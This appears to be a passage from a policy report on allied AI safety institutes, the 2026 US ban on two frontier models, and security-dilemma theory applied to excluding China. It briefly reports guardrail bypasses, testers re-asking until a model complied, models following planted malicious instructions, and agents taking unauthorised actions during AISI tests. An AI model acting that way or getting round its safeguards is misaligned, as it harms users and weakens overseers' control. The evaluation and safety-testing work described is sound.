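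A single institute could have learned most of these lessons on its own. Singapore could have hired Kiswahili speakers, and Britain could have found the faults in its own test environment. But an institute working alone cannot check whether another institute gets the same results from the same test. If Britain and Australia get different scores for a model, they need a common baseline to tell whether the difference comes from the model or from the testers. The exercises gave the members some of that baseline, which moved them towards a shared view of risk.

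They did much less to show that nobody was hiding anything. The institutes were studying test methods rather than looking for unknown dangers in unreleased models, and they published what they learned. The country that hosts most frontier developers was also missing from the 2025 lists.

Cooperation between Britain and the United States has gone deeper. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had worked with both countries' institutes to test and strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers had given deep access to their systems. Testers with such access can look for hidden dangers themselves instead of relying on a foreign government's summary.

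Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries were "extremely interested" in the lessons from AISI after its evaluation of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as partners for future work. She did not say which countries had approached Britain. If France and Canada were among them, two of the Network's own members wanted more than they were getting through it.

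### The ban of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government cut its allies off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic had recently released Mythos 5 as the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 as a general-purpose version of Mythos 5. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

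The reason was apparently a safety finding. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that an American company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' guardrails and unlock their hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the problem was serious. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

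Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, and reportedly learned that there was "zero chance". That phrase came from one anonymous source in the *Telegraph*. American officials also indicated that they would be more likely to lift the ban for the whole world than for one ally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

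The ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But some of the roughly 200 organisations that had received the older Mythos Preview kept access to it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

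G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Their delegations discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models despite the ban. Several delegations raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources, says the partners could have been countries or companies.

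European leaders argued mostly from shared interests. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said both sides would benefit if Europeans could use the best models, since their financial systems were connected. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology to be available to all countries. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued more bluntly that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today.

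Diplomats quoted by The National also argued for the scheme by saying that trusted partners should exchange innovations if Washington did not want China to catch up. The leaders were mainly asking for models to use, not test results, although the EU also wanted Mythos in order to study its implications.

The summit produced no agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on finance, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Macron expected progress within weeks.

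Progress came outside the G7. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Mint's *Trump administration rolls back part of Anthropic model ban* reports that there were dozens of them, and Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had accepted conditions, including proactive work on security. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. There was no longer an immediate need for an exemption, but the department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

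By December 2026 there was no public sign that the G7 had adopted the scheme. The phrase "trusted partner" was instead being used for a White House programme that gives chosen companies early access to advanced models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty in September about how the programme worked.

Many foreign users now depend on similar programmes that the developers run. In November OpenAI announced that it was supplying NATO's communications agency with cyber defence models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* adds that the company already had partnerships with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

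The San Francisco Declaration on supply chains, signed the same month, did not guarantee access to models either. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) mentions no such promise. (Anews lists nine partners, one more than EconoTimes counted.) In August, researchers at the University of Surrey had recommended that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The G7 could have produced such a guarantee, but apparently did not.

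### Depending on one supplier

The ban showed that an ally can lose access to a model overnight, with no say in the decision. It also showed how much the allies rely on a single country for frontier models and for knowledge of those models' faults.

Closed channels are supposed to carry findings like the way round Fable's guardrails. AISI had just spent weeks testing those guardrails, so it was well placed to judge how serious the problem was. It is not publicly known whether American officials showed AISI the evidence before they acted. Either the channel failed when it was needed, or it gave AISI a warning that did not spare Britain from the ban.

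British officials remained anxious after the ban ended. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. When Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, an unnamed government source said national security officials feared a lasting change. Britain belongs to the Network and the Five Eyes and has the closest testing partnership with the United States, but its government was preparing for its main partner to cut it off.

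Later that month a senior American official explained why the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). That priority is understandable, but it could mean that a model able to attack Britain's networks already exists while British testers are still waiting to see it.

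The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* relays the *Telegraph*'s account that Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Being an ally therefore helped, since it is hard to imagine China winning the same concession. But Britain regained its access by persuasion, and the US could still withdraw it.

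### Access is not the same as information

The June ban is weaker evidence against the channels than it first appears. It stopped people from using two models, but a government's institute can still receive warnings about a model that the government can't use. The legal basis for the order also referred to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so the order may have been aimed mainly at them rather than at the allies.

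Some technical cooperation survived. The Network's July meeting in Seoul went ahead, and British testers were working with Mythos 5 that summer. In the runs that AISI reported in August, its agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic, the model's American developer, responded to the allied institute's findings by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening its containment and monitoring.

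Officials could also have continued to exchange sensitive findings out of sight.

But findings are only a partial substitute for access, because a government without the model cannot check them. So the dispute over Mythos 5.1 would have mattered even if the Americans had shared all their results.

### Hosts and guests

The United States needs the least reassurance of any member. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI's testing agreements cover all five major American developers. Partners therefore mainly offer the United States extra testers, additional languages and a second opinion.

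Britain has a well-funded institute but, according to Reuters, no major AI developer of its own. Its testers can find dangers that others miss if American companies supply the models and the American government does not object. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. It also reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework. British officials may have seen the framework privately, but outsiders cannot tell what standard the American reviewers apply.

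The EU is in a different position because it has a large market and its own AI law. Even so, it spent the summer asking for access to Mythos, and ENISA still did not have Mythos 5.1 in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but the models at the centre of the 2026 disputes were all American.

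Members such as Kenya had less access to lose. In the joint exercises, Kenyan evaluators helped design fraud tasks, review results in Kiswahili and analyse how agents attempt to hack. They may have learned more from this than their British colleagues did, though the Kenyan government does not seem to have said whether it feels safer.

Governments are preparing to rely less on the United States. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios in July 2026 that they would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". His company stands to profit from that, but the European Commission was already planning large computing centres of its own, and Britain was looking for partners among the middle powers. Some of this is ordinary industrial policy. Governments would probably want domestic AI companies even if they trusted Washington completely,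 but the ban gave them a security reason as well.

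## Why might a closed channel make an excluded state suspicious, and when would it not?

An excluded state usually knows that a closed channel exists but not what passes through it, so it has to guess the purpose. Chinese officials could conclude that the members are keeping dangerous information from careless people, or that they are pooling their tests to stay ahead of China. The same announcement from London or Washington would fit either conclusion. Political scientists have studied such guesses for half a century. Their theories explain how exclusion can alarm a state that nobody means to harm, and suggest when a sensible outsider would learn very little from being left out.

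### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem that Jervis made central to the field in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Suppose two neighbouring countries don't want a conflict, but one moves tanks to the border because it fears an invasion. The other responds by buying more tanks, which the first takes as proof that it was right to worry. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), explains that this logic underlies the "spiral model", in which states that seek only security still end up competing and damage their relations.

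Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain when the trap is weaker. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when each side expects the other to cooperate, when a player loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting, and when both gain much from mutual cooperation and lose much from mutual betrayal. The trap is also weaker when defence has the advantage over attack, and when observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. It is strongest when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

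Many AI safety findings can be used for either defence or attack. A full log of how Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network would help a British hospital close the same gaps in its own systems, but it would also help an intelligence agency break into a Chinese hospital's. Beijing cannot tell from the transfer which use the recipient intends. Other findings, such as fraud tests in Kiswahili, are plainly harmless. By Jervis's reasoning, an exchange of hacking results should therefore worry China more than an exchange of translated test questions, even if the same officials run both.

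How much the members should care about this worry depends on whether China is greedy or insecure, a distinction *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) makes. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but the same measures can make an insecure state feel less safe and behave worse. The allies are as unsure of China's aims as China is of theirs. They could gain by making their channel less alarming if China is mainly insecure, but lose by opening it if China is greedy.

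### Allies and adversaries at once

Jervis's basic case has two sides, while a closed channel involves at least three governments. Snyder extended the dilemma to alliances in 1984. A state that firmly supports its ally risks entrapment, or being dragged into the ally's quarrels, while weak support gives the ally reason to fear abandonment. Each ally also has to choose between firmness and conciliation towards their common opponent, and this choice interacts with the first. Firmness towards the opponent shows the ally that the state is reliable, but the opponent sees it as hostility. Conciliation calms the opponent but may leave the ally wondering what the state has secretly agreed with the opponent.

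In 2026, Britain mostly feared that the United States would abandon it. Washington could have eased that fear by sending London more test results through the Five Eyes, but Beijing might then have seen the allies as uniting against it. If American officials had instead briefed Beijing about Mythos 5.1 while British testers were still waiting for the model, Beijing might have relaxed, but London would have resented it. It may therefore be hard to reassure one government without making the other suspicious.

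Snyder compared the European alliances of 1904–1914 with NATO during the Cold War and found the alliance dilemma more severe where there were several great powers than where there were two. Allies' policies towards the adversary were also more constrained where there were several. Frontier AI looks more like the two-power case, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. On this view, Washington has some freedom to talk to Beijing, since its partners have no equivalent supplier to turn to. Sharing a test result is also a much smaller commitment than stationing troops in an ally's territory, so it should reassure the ally less and alarm the opponent less.

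### Reassurance at a cost

Announcing that the channel is for safety would persuade few outsiders, because a group seeking an advantage would say the same. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models a more effective approach, in which states reassure each other with costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take. Its central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd used the model to discuss how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sought to reassure other states at the end of the Cold War.

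A group of AI safety institutes could send a costly signal by telling a Chinese developer about a flaw in its model that the members could have exploited. The members would lose a way into Chinese systems, and a group that cared mostly about that kind of advantage would keep quiet. The warning would therefore be evidence of the group's motives that a press release could not provide. The sacrifice must not be too great, however. If the flaw also affected unpatched American models, even a well-meaning government might decide that the warning was too risky to send.

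Membership rules can be a signal too. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, used NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to examine the conjecture that institutions adopt restrictive criteria to learn whom to trust, since only states committed to cooperation will take the trouble to meet them. Published criteria would also show an excluded state which condition it had failed and what it would have to change. The Network has apparently published none, so Chinese officials cannot tell whether China failed a test or the organisers had ruled it out from the start.

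### How transparency can expose a state

A group with good intentions may still refuse to share. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show why with a model in which state A wants to prevent state B from arming in secret. Any deal between them requires monitoring that makes A likely enough to catch B cheating but doesn't reveal so much about B's forces that B becomes unsafe.

Sometimes A can rely on its own spies and satellites, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible only if

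δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects secret arming in any one period, λ is the chance that B's effort succeeds in that period, and k is what the effort costs B. S is the total value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A had caught and punished it. δ is how much the states care about the next period compared with this one. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

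In an invented example, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 1, G is 3 and k is 0.1, which makes the temptation 0.44. If A has only a 10% chance of spotting the effort, the expected loss is about 0.25, less than the temptation, so B will cheat. If A has a 50% chance, the loss rises to 0.54 and the deal holds. When A's spies cannot spot the effort reliably enough for the deal to hold, B has to let in inspectors, who may also learn where B is weak. In some cases no degree of openness would satisfy both sides.

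Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in Cold War negotiations and in the conventional arms competition between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections for fear they would reveal weaknesses in its forces. Limits on capital ships were more successful because states could verify them through espionage, without inspections. The most useful case here is Iraq after the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Because the inspections were incomplete, they never convinced other governments that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war.

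An American official could withhold a jailbreak from China for a similar reason, since anyone who knows a model's faults could use them to attack it. The comparison is imperfect because Coe and Vaynman studied deals to limit weapons, where one state checks whether another is complying, and China and the United States have no such deal on AI. Their theory explains why a cautious government might keep safety findings from a rival, but it does not predict whether the rival will believe that explanation.

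### A small model of exclusion

Whether exclusion should make China more suspicious depends on how often a group with good intentions would also have excluded it. The short calculation below illustrates this, using only invented numbers.

Let h be the excluded state's belief, before it learns of its exclusion, that the group behind the channel mainly seeks an advantage over it. Let a be the chance that such a group keeps the channel closed, and b the chance that a group with safety aims also keeps it closed. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the updated belief is

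ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

Imagine a hundred groups, of which 40 seek an advantage (h = 0.4) and 60 care about safety. If 90% of the advantage-seeking groups keep their channel closed (a = 0.9) and 30% of the safety-minded groups do the same (b = 0.3), there are 36 closed groups of the first kind and 18 of the second. A closed channel should then raise the outsider's belief that a group seeks an advantage from 0.4 to 0.67, or 36 out of 54. If b is 0.6, the belief rises only to 0.5, because 36 safety-minded groups also stay closed. If b is 0.9, the belief stays at 0.4, because both kinds of group are equally likely to exclude the outsider.

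How suspicious exclusion makes an outsider depends on the ratio of a to b. Exclusion is informative only if a well-meaning group would probably have let the outsider in. The outsider's starting belief also matters, as the next table shows for a fixed value of a.

| Belief before exclusion (h) | Belief after, if b = 0.9 | Belief after, if b = 0.6 | Belief after, if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
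| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

A state that is already fairly sure of the group's bad intentions cannot become much more suspicious. Its belief rises by at most 12 points here, compared with 27 points for the undecided state in the middle row. A state that reacts little to exclusion may therefore be among those that trust the group least. Chinese officials do not publish their estimates, but public opinion gives a rough idea of the climate they work in. *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Chinese opinion, found mostly unfavourable views of the United States, although most people thought friendly relations important for China's economy.

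By the same arithmetic, an invitation should reassure an outsider under the conditions that make exclusion alarming. If b is 0.3 and the group admits the outsider, the outsider's belief in bad intentions should fall from 0.4 to about 0.09. If b is 0.9, it should stay at 0.4.

This assumes that an advantage-seeking group would almost always exclude the outsider, but it might not. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors can include spies, and a group that wanted to study Chinese models could invite Chinese scientists for that purpose. If Beijing expected this, it might set a at 0.6 and b at 0.9. Exclusion would then mildly reassure Beijing, lowering its belief from 0.4 to 0.31.

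### What could change b

The value of b varies by channel. The Five Eyes existed for decades before anyone worried about frontier models, and it excludes Germany and Japan. No Chinese analyst can have expected an invitation, even if the members' aims were benign, so China should learn almost nothing from not receiving one. It should also learn almost nothing from being denied findings such as working jailbreaks, which a careful institute would keep from nearly every government.

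The Network, by contrast, includes governments with no American defence treaty, and its joint tests have covered a freely downloadable model and tasks in Mandarin. A group interested only in safety could have let China into work like this at little risk, which suggests a lower b. Exclusion from the most harmless work can therefore be the most revealing, because secrecy is harder to explain there.

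In 2024, a well-meaning organiser might still have left China out because it had no obvious government institute to send, or because politicians at home would have objected. The first explanation is weaker now that China has set up its own body.

Originator control raises b in the narrower channels. A Chinese analyst who knows the rule should hesitate to blame Canada for a silence that Washington may have required. But the analyst might ask why Canada agreed to receive safety information through a channel with that rule when it could have set up another.

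Several exclusions may not be several independent pieces of evidence. With b at 0.6, one exclusion raises the belief from 0.4 to 0.5, and three independent ones would raise it to 0.69. But if all three result from one political decision in Washington, the second and third add little. An analyst in Beijing who counted the Network, the Five Eyes and the British–Canadian partnership as independent evidence would overstate the case against the allies.

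The hardest problem is that b depends on how the excluded state thinks others see it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three ways poor information leads to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is an imperfect view of what it has done, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what it believes. All three can occur here. Beijing may doubt the allies' aims, believe they are exchanging attack tools when they mostly exchange test methods, and not realise how dangerous it looks to the allies.

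Misunderstanding affects b. Suppose a British official believes that a Chinese institute would hand a jailbreak to military hackers, and withholds it to protect the public. A Chinese official knows that the institute would have used it only to repair Chinese models. To that official, a group concerned with safety had no reason to withhold the jailbreak, so b looks low and the exclusion looks hostile. Both officials are reasoning sensibly from what they know. Publishing the conditions a recipient would have to meet might help, because the Chinese side could then see what the British side fears.

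### Do governments reason like this?

Offensive realists would reject this calculation because they hold that states cannot know each other's intentions and so have to assume the worst. If they are right, Beijing treated the Network as hostile from the day it began, and excluding it changed nothing. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the rival view by having people play Kydd's model in a laboratory. Cooperative signals built trust as Kydd predicted, but players cooperated less than the model implied, and their initial trust in each other mattered greatly. An invitation might therefore do less good in practice than the formula suggests.

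Governments also decide in groups, and groups are slow to change their minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) found that small groups initially judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and revised their views less when new information arrived. If judgements about motives work the same way, a committee in Beijing that formed its opinion of the Network in 2024 may barely react to what the Network does now.

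Other biases push towards suspicion. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, found that groups are as prone as individuals to read accidents as deliberate acts and to discount a proposal because a rival made it. An excluded state could therefore mistake a clumsy omission for a plot or distrust a sincere invitation. Officials in the same government also hold different prior beliefs. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, presented members of Israel's parliament with costly signals in a survey experiment. The signals worked on average, but their credibility varied more with the politicians' foreign policy outlook than with their military or political experience, so two Chinese officials could interpret the same membership list differently.

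Culture may also affect how an excluded state interprets a closed channel. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, reviewed psychological research on the United States and China for the US Army War College. American observers tend to explain ambiguous behaviour by the actor's character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. Chinese officials might therefore be readier than Americans to attribute an exclusion to legal or domestic constraints, which would raise b. Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, which would raise h. We can't tell from this research which tendency would be stronger in a ministry that handles AI policy.

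These findings weaken the model as a forecast of what China will believe, but they do less to weaken it as a standard for how officials should reason. By that standard, an official in Beijing who assumes that only a hostile group would stay closed is wrong to ignore b altogether, as is an official in London who assumes that good intentions are obvious from outside.

### Experiments in China and the United States

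The closest experimental evidence comes from *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024), which reports a survey experiment on members of the public in two rival countries. The experiment examined how far people think in the way that produces a security dilemma, and whether asking them to consider the other side's point of view would help.

The answers were consistent with the security dilemma, most strongly among Chinese respondents. Considering the other side's view often moved people towards policies of escalation, whereas many scholars had expected empathy to calm them. The effect seems to depend on what a person already believes. Someone who thinks the other country is hostile may imagine its hostile plans more vividly when they try to take its perspective. Abbe, drawing on the wider literature, similarly warns that taking an adversary's perspective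 can make matters worse when people already feel highly threatened.

If this carries over to AI, the allies cannot expect to reduce suspicion just by asking Chinese officials to see things from the allies' side. A Chinese official with a high h who imagines a meeting of the Network may imagine the allies discussing how to contain China. The official would need some reason, such as minutes or a visit, to imagine them discussing test methods instead.

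A later analysis, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), suggests the opposite. It uses survey and experimental data from both countries to study attitudes to the South China Sea dispute. It reports that perspective taking reduced support for escalation, although little of the effect worked through perceptions of the security dilemma. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. The paper has not been peer reviewed, so it deserves less weight than Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's. Both findings could hold if the effect of perspective taking varies between disputes and between people.

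Both studies are about the public, and officials may think differently. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared how political elites and ordinary people responded to 162 paired experimental treatments, and found that scholars had exaggerated the gap between the two groups. Surveys of the public are therefore a better guide to officials' views than critics suppose. Still, officials who handle AI policy in Beijing may differ from the public because they read intelligence reports that survey respondents have not seen.

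The subject matter is a bigger obstacle, because military disputes bring to mind ships and missiles, while few people can picture an international network of testing institutes. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) found that experimental effects shrink when a scenario contains more context, and real officials have far more context than any questionnaire provides. No published experiment appears to have asked Chinese participants what they infer from being excluded from a safety network. Such an experiment could tell some participants that these networks usually admit rivals and others that they usually do not. If the first group became more suspicious than the second, the result would support the role that b plays in the model.

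### What "offset" means

The objection that a closed channel causes as much suspicion as it relieves means little without a common unit for measuring suspicion. Suppose the British government's estimate of the chance that Washington is hiding a dangerous model falls from 30% to 20%, while the Chinese government's estimate of the chance that the allies seek an advantage rises from 40% to 50%. These ten-point changes do not cancel out, because they are changes in different governments' beliefs about different things.

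The channel's benefit and the suspicion it causes can be compared by their effect on an outcome that matters to everyone. One such outcome is a race, in which governments press developers to neglect safety to get ahead. Another is a crisis, which could begin when a state mistakes a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Suppose that the chance of a serious crisis in the next five years would be 10% without the channel, that early warnings between allies lower it by two percentage points, and that Chinese suspicion raises it by one. The risk is then 9%, and suspicion has offset half the benefit. If suspicion raised the risk by three points instead, the channel would make a crisis more likely overall. These numbers are also invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

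The answer may depend on which outcome is considered. The same channel could prevent crises, because its members repair their systems in time, and also speed up a race, because China responds by investing more. In *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*, Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020) describe a similar problem in the debate over NATO's growth, where most participants had focused on a single issue, such as relations with Russia. They reviewed the consequences for several parties and stressed that any verdict depends on what would have happened otherwise.

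A closed channel can be compared with at least three alternatives. Its members could have shared nothing, published everything that was safe to publish, or admitted China to part of the work. The channel could look good compared with sharing nothing but poor compared with admitting China. Beijing also has other reasons to distrust Washington, so the comparison must count only the distrust that the channel adds.

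A change in belief affects the risk only if it changes what a government does. Suppose that China would speed up its AI programme only if it put the probability that the allies sought an advantage above 0.6. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 would then make no difference, while a rise to 0.67 would start a race. A government that had already decided to race would act the same in either case. The same test applies to reassuring allies. If British hospitals would have installed the same repairs on the same day without an American warning, the relief that the warning brought in London has not made a crisis less likely.

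## Do the same partnerships also serve competition with China?

American officials openly use some of the same institutions and partners for AI safety and for competition with China. Britain's record is more mixed, and several members of the Network have taken little visible part in the competition. Chinese analysts cannot see what members share through closed channels, but they can read the agreements members have signed with each other and what members have published about Chinese models since 2025.

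### New names and a new mandate

When Britain renamed its AI safety institute in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse images, rather than bias or freedom of speech. His announcement was about misuse and crime, not foreign competitors.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the institute's testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also told CAISI to assess the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. CAISI was also to look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' models, and to oppose foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies. A month later the White House's AI Action Plan called on CAISI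 to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party positions.

CAISI therefore has a safety task and a competitive task, and often carries out both on the same model. This mandate fits NIST's statement that CAISI takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese official who wanted to discuss a model's faults with CAISI would be talking to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls that keep advanced American chips from Chinese companies.

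### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first report on a Chinese developer, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It included serious safety findings that would matter to a company considering DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But the report also compared prices and counted downloads, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

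In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it solved 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On one set of mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss.

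A defender can use the hacking score to judge what an attacker could do with the model. The download figures show how many people a fault might affect, but the comparison with OpenAI's model is mainly about market share. The published findings include no test of the model's safeguards.

CAISI next tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, close to GPT-5. DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with newer American models. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI also found that the gap between the two countries was widening, while an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. The Decoder suspected CAISI of a political agenda. The two measures use different tests, so their disagreement doesn't prove bias. CAISI also published a result that did not favour American companies, finding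 that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests.

### The British study of July 2026

AISI approached DeepSeek V4-Pro differently. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which contains the estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap, compares open-weight models with closed ones. AISI chose V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as candidates for the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks and did not mention China.

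The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst could do some of them, while others required deep knowledge of cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The testers also ran the models on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones". There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that had not been at the cyber frontier.

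Safeguards barely slowed the testers: when V4-Pro refused a task, they repeated the request a few times until it complied. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI cautioned that it had not tuned its methods to the open-weight models and had probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI gave a defensive reason for measuring the gap. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. The gap therefore shows how long defenders have to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available to anyone. Measuring it is ordinary safety work, but the preparation time mainly benefits organisations that can use the best closed models. American developers restrict access from China, so a Chinese hospital gets less help from those months than a British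 one. A Chinese official could reasonably see the gap as giving the allies time to prepare while leaving China at a disadvantage.

Others quickly treated the study as a measure of who was winning the AI race. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported it alongside an argument from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that the latest developments showed America should not slow AI development with excessive regulation. The direction of a result is a poor guide to the testers' motives, because CAISI's finding of a widening gap could support a claim of American success, and AISI's finding of a narrowing gap could support a call to speed up.

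### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes jointly assessed Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for letting anyone download it. This is the clearest documented case of allied institutes pooling their work on a Chinese model.

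They used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of that flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more exact ExploitBench scores.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, on average |
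|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits.

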